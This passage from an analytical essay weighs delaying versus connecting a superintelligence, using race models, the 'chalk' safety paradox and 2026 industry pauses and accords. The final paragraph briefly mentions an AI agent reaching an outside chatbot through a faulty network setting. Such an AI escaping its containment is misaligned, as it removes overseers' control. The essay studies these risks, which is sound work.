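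The choice to count only living people is harder to defend. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, so including them makes the loss much larger. Bostrom notes his earlier finding that, if future generations count, even very long delays could be best when they lower the risk of extinction. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he appears to have replied that he would not argue that the paper's standpoint is the correct one. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

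Living people would also disagree with each other. The old and the seriously ill have more reason to want an early launch, since they may not survive a long delay. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer system and will probably still be alive to benefit from it.

### Whether delay enlarges the step

Delay could make the eventual connection more dangerous. If developers keep training the system offline, it will be more capable when they connect it than it was at the start, so it can do more damage if it fails.

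Suppose that safety work cuts the chance of failure by 30% a year, while the damage a failure could do doubles every year. After two years, the chance of failure is 49% of what it was and the damage is four times as great, so the expected harm has almost doubled. In general, if the chance falls at rate $r$ and the damage grows at rate $a$, expected harm after time $t$ is

$$p_0 L_0\, e^{(a-r)t},$$

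which falls only if $r$ is greater than $a$.

Developers can set $a$ to zero by testing a finished system instead of training it further. This answers the objection for a single developer, but it gives up some progress and does not stop a rival from training. The objection is also weaker once the system could already cause the worst possible outcome. If that outcome is human extinction, a stronger system cannot do more damage, so any reduction in the chance of failure is a gain. The larger step is therefore most worrying for systems still well short of superintelligence.

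Bostrom points out that hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a pause in training, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended. People would also have had less time to get used to weaker systems. Keeping only the newest system offline lessens this lack of experience, because people can go on using and learning from older ones.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, take the objection much further and argue that safety measures in general may be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so if she were given it, she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

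The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful the AI is at its first failure, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures are likely to make the AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the false one. They define a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so none of the 2026 incidents would count.

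Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One is to deny the first premise, in the optimistic hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. They also think near-perfect safety requires very precise control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage almost at random. Even if an AI's power to protect people kept pace with its power to harm them, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief lapse could be disastrous.

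Others deny the second premise. They accept that a failure will occur but want to limit the damage, for example with a net under the climber. The philosophers do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as preparing an antiviral drug for a known threat. But they doubt that such measures could work against a very powerful AI, and suspect that the measures would also delay the first failure until it was worse. They concede that some measures both limit the damage and make failure less likely. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, would reduce the chance of a fall and give the climber something to grab if she slipped.

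The last group of replies rejects the third premise as a guide to action, because the first failure is not all that matters. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and someone can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total death toll falls from 432,000 to 430,000. Saving the village is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but question whether AI disasters are as certain and as independent of each other as the three attacks. Other replies in this group are that people may learn from a failure, or that AI may do enough good beforehand to outweigh it. The philosophers find both too speculative to rely on.

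The argument against delay depends mostly on failure being certain. Suppose a system connected now would certainly fail and cause 1 unit of harm, while one connected later would cause 10 units if it failed. Delay is still better if it brings the chance of failure below 10%. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that nobody can make a powerful system that safe forever. They may be right, but they have only given reasons to doubt that it can be done, and have not shown that failure is certain.

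Isolation is also only partly like chalk. It lets developers build a more capable system before anything goes badly wrong, but it is closer to the handles in that it limits how far a failure can spread while the system is isolated. The danger that the climber illustrates arises mainly when the delay ends, if developers have used the time to make the system stronger and have learned little about controlling it.

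### A race between two developers

A developer that waits may let a rival connect first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this competitive pressure with several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

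A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. If $e$ is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of $n$ teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster, at a cost of $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

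$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. More enmity or more teams therefore mean less safety. A larger $\mu$ means more safety, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners achieves little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
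|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when teams have information about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader has a reason to cut precautions if it sees a rival close behind.

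A simpler example with the same values shows how this affects connection. Two developers each have a superintelligence offline. Connecting a system now has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and testing it first reduces that to 5%. Whoever connects first wins, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives the expected value to one developer.

| Enmity | Developer's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival connects |
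|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | 0.475 | 0 |
| 1 | Connect | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | Wait | 0.855 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | Connect | 0.70 | 0.63 |

When enmity is 1, each developer does better by connecting, whatever the other does. So both connect, and each gets 0.35 instead of the 0.475 it would have got if both had waited. The rest of the world faces a 30% chance of disaster instead of 5%.

When enmity is 0.2, a developer does better by waiting if its rival waits, and by connecting if its rival connects. It should wait if it thinks the rival is more than 31% likely to wait. Credible information about each other's plans may be enough to get these developers to wait. Fierce rivals also need a penalty, and one worth more than 0.35 would make waiting their better choice in every case. The need for a penalty begins at an enmity of about 0.53.

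In both models, being first matters enormously. If Hanson is right that no single project could overtake everyone else, the second developer to connect would still do well, so developers would be less tempted to hurry. Both models also treat every developer as equally willing to take risks, but *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), by Binder, suggests that developers may differ. In Binder's model, people who care mainly about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, if a new technique cut the risk from 50% to 20%, a selfish developer who had been waiting might decide to connect.

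In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work without a binding promise from the other, which the most extreme account of the AI race would not predict. Their summer pauses probably overlapped, which would have reduced how much ground each lost to the other. But the pauses were short and partial, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says of the two companies that "neither is stopping." A developer that accepts a two-week delay might still refuse a two-year one, especially with a superintelligence ready to connect.

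### What could make waiting joint

Bostrom thinks a pause is least likely to backfire when the leading developer uses up some of its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A lead that short might allow the 3.6-month pause in his model, but probably not the 1.3-year one. Any pause longer than the lead would require rivals to wait too.

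A company's own rules can commit it to a pause, but the company can rewrite them, so competitors cannot safely rely on them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal safety rules, required it to. A White House official said that the company had informed the government voluntarily. Anthropic had also promised to pause if its models became too capable, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

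The frontier companies also signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. Each company can see from it that the others share the worry, which could help if enmity is low. But a company faces no penalty for ignoring the letter after signing it, so it would not restrain the fierce rivals in the example. Anthropic has since called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". "Lawful" presumably refers to competition law, which can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

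Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026): outside evaluators inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to only the first step and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Evaluators could tell each company whether the other was keeping its word. But neither promise requires anyone to slow down, and the other two steps, which would, depend on other companies and governments.

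On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. A company could comply with it and still connect a superintelligence to the internet without delay, if its own controls allowed it. All six companies are American, so the accord gives them no assurance about developers elsewhere.

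A government could make waiting compulsory, with penalties large enough to make a fierce rival wait. Bostrom warns that sensible safety criteria would be hard to define precisely enough in law. An exemption for national security might also move the work into military projects, where fewer people could examine it. An international ban would avoid some of these problems, but it might never end. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to go into cold water but keeps putting it off.

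He is more hopeful about a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both sides might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could verify that their biggest data centres were idle. A promise to keep a system offline would be harder to check. Training a large model uses a great deal of electricity, but one faulty network setting can be enough to create a connection, like the one that let OpenAI's agent reach an outside chatbot. Inspectors would need access to the network itself, and a developer might fear that they would pass its secrets to rivals.
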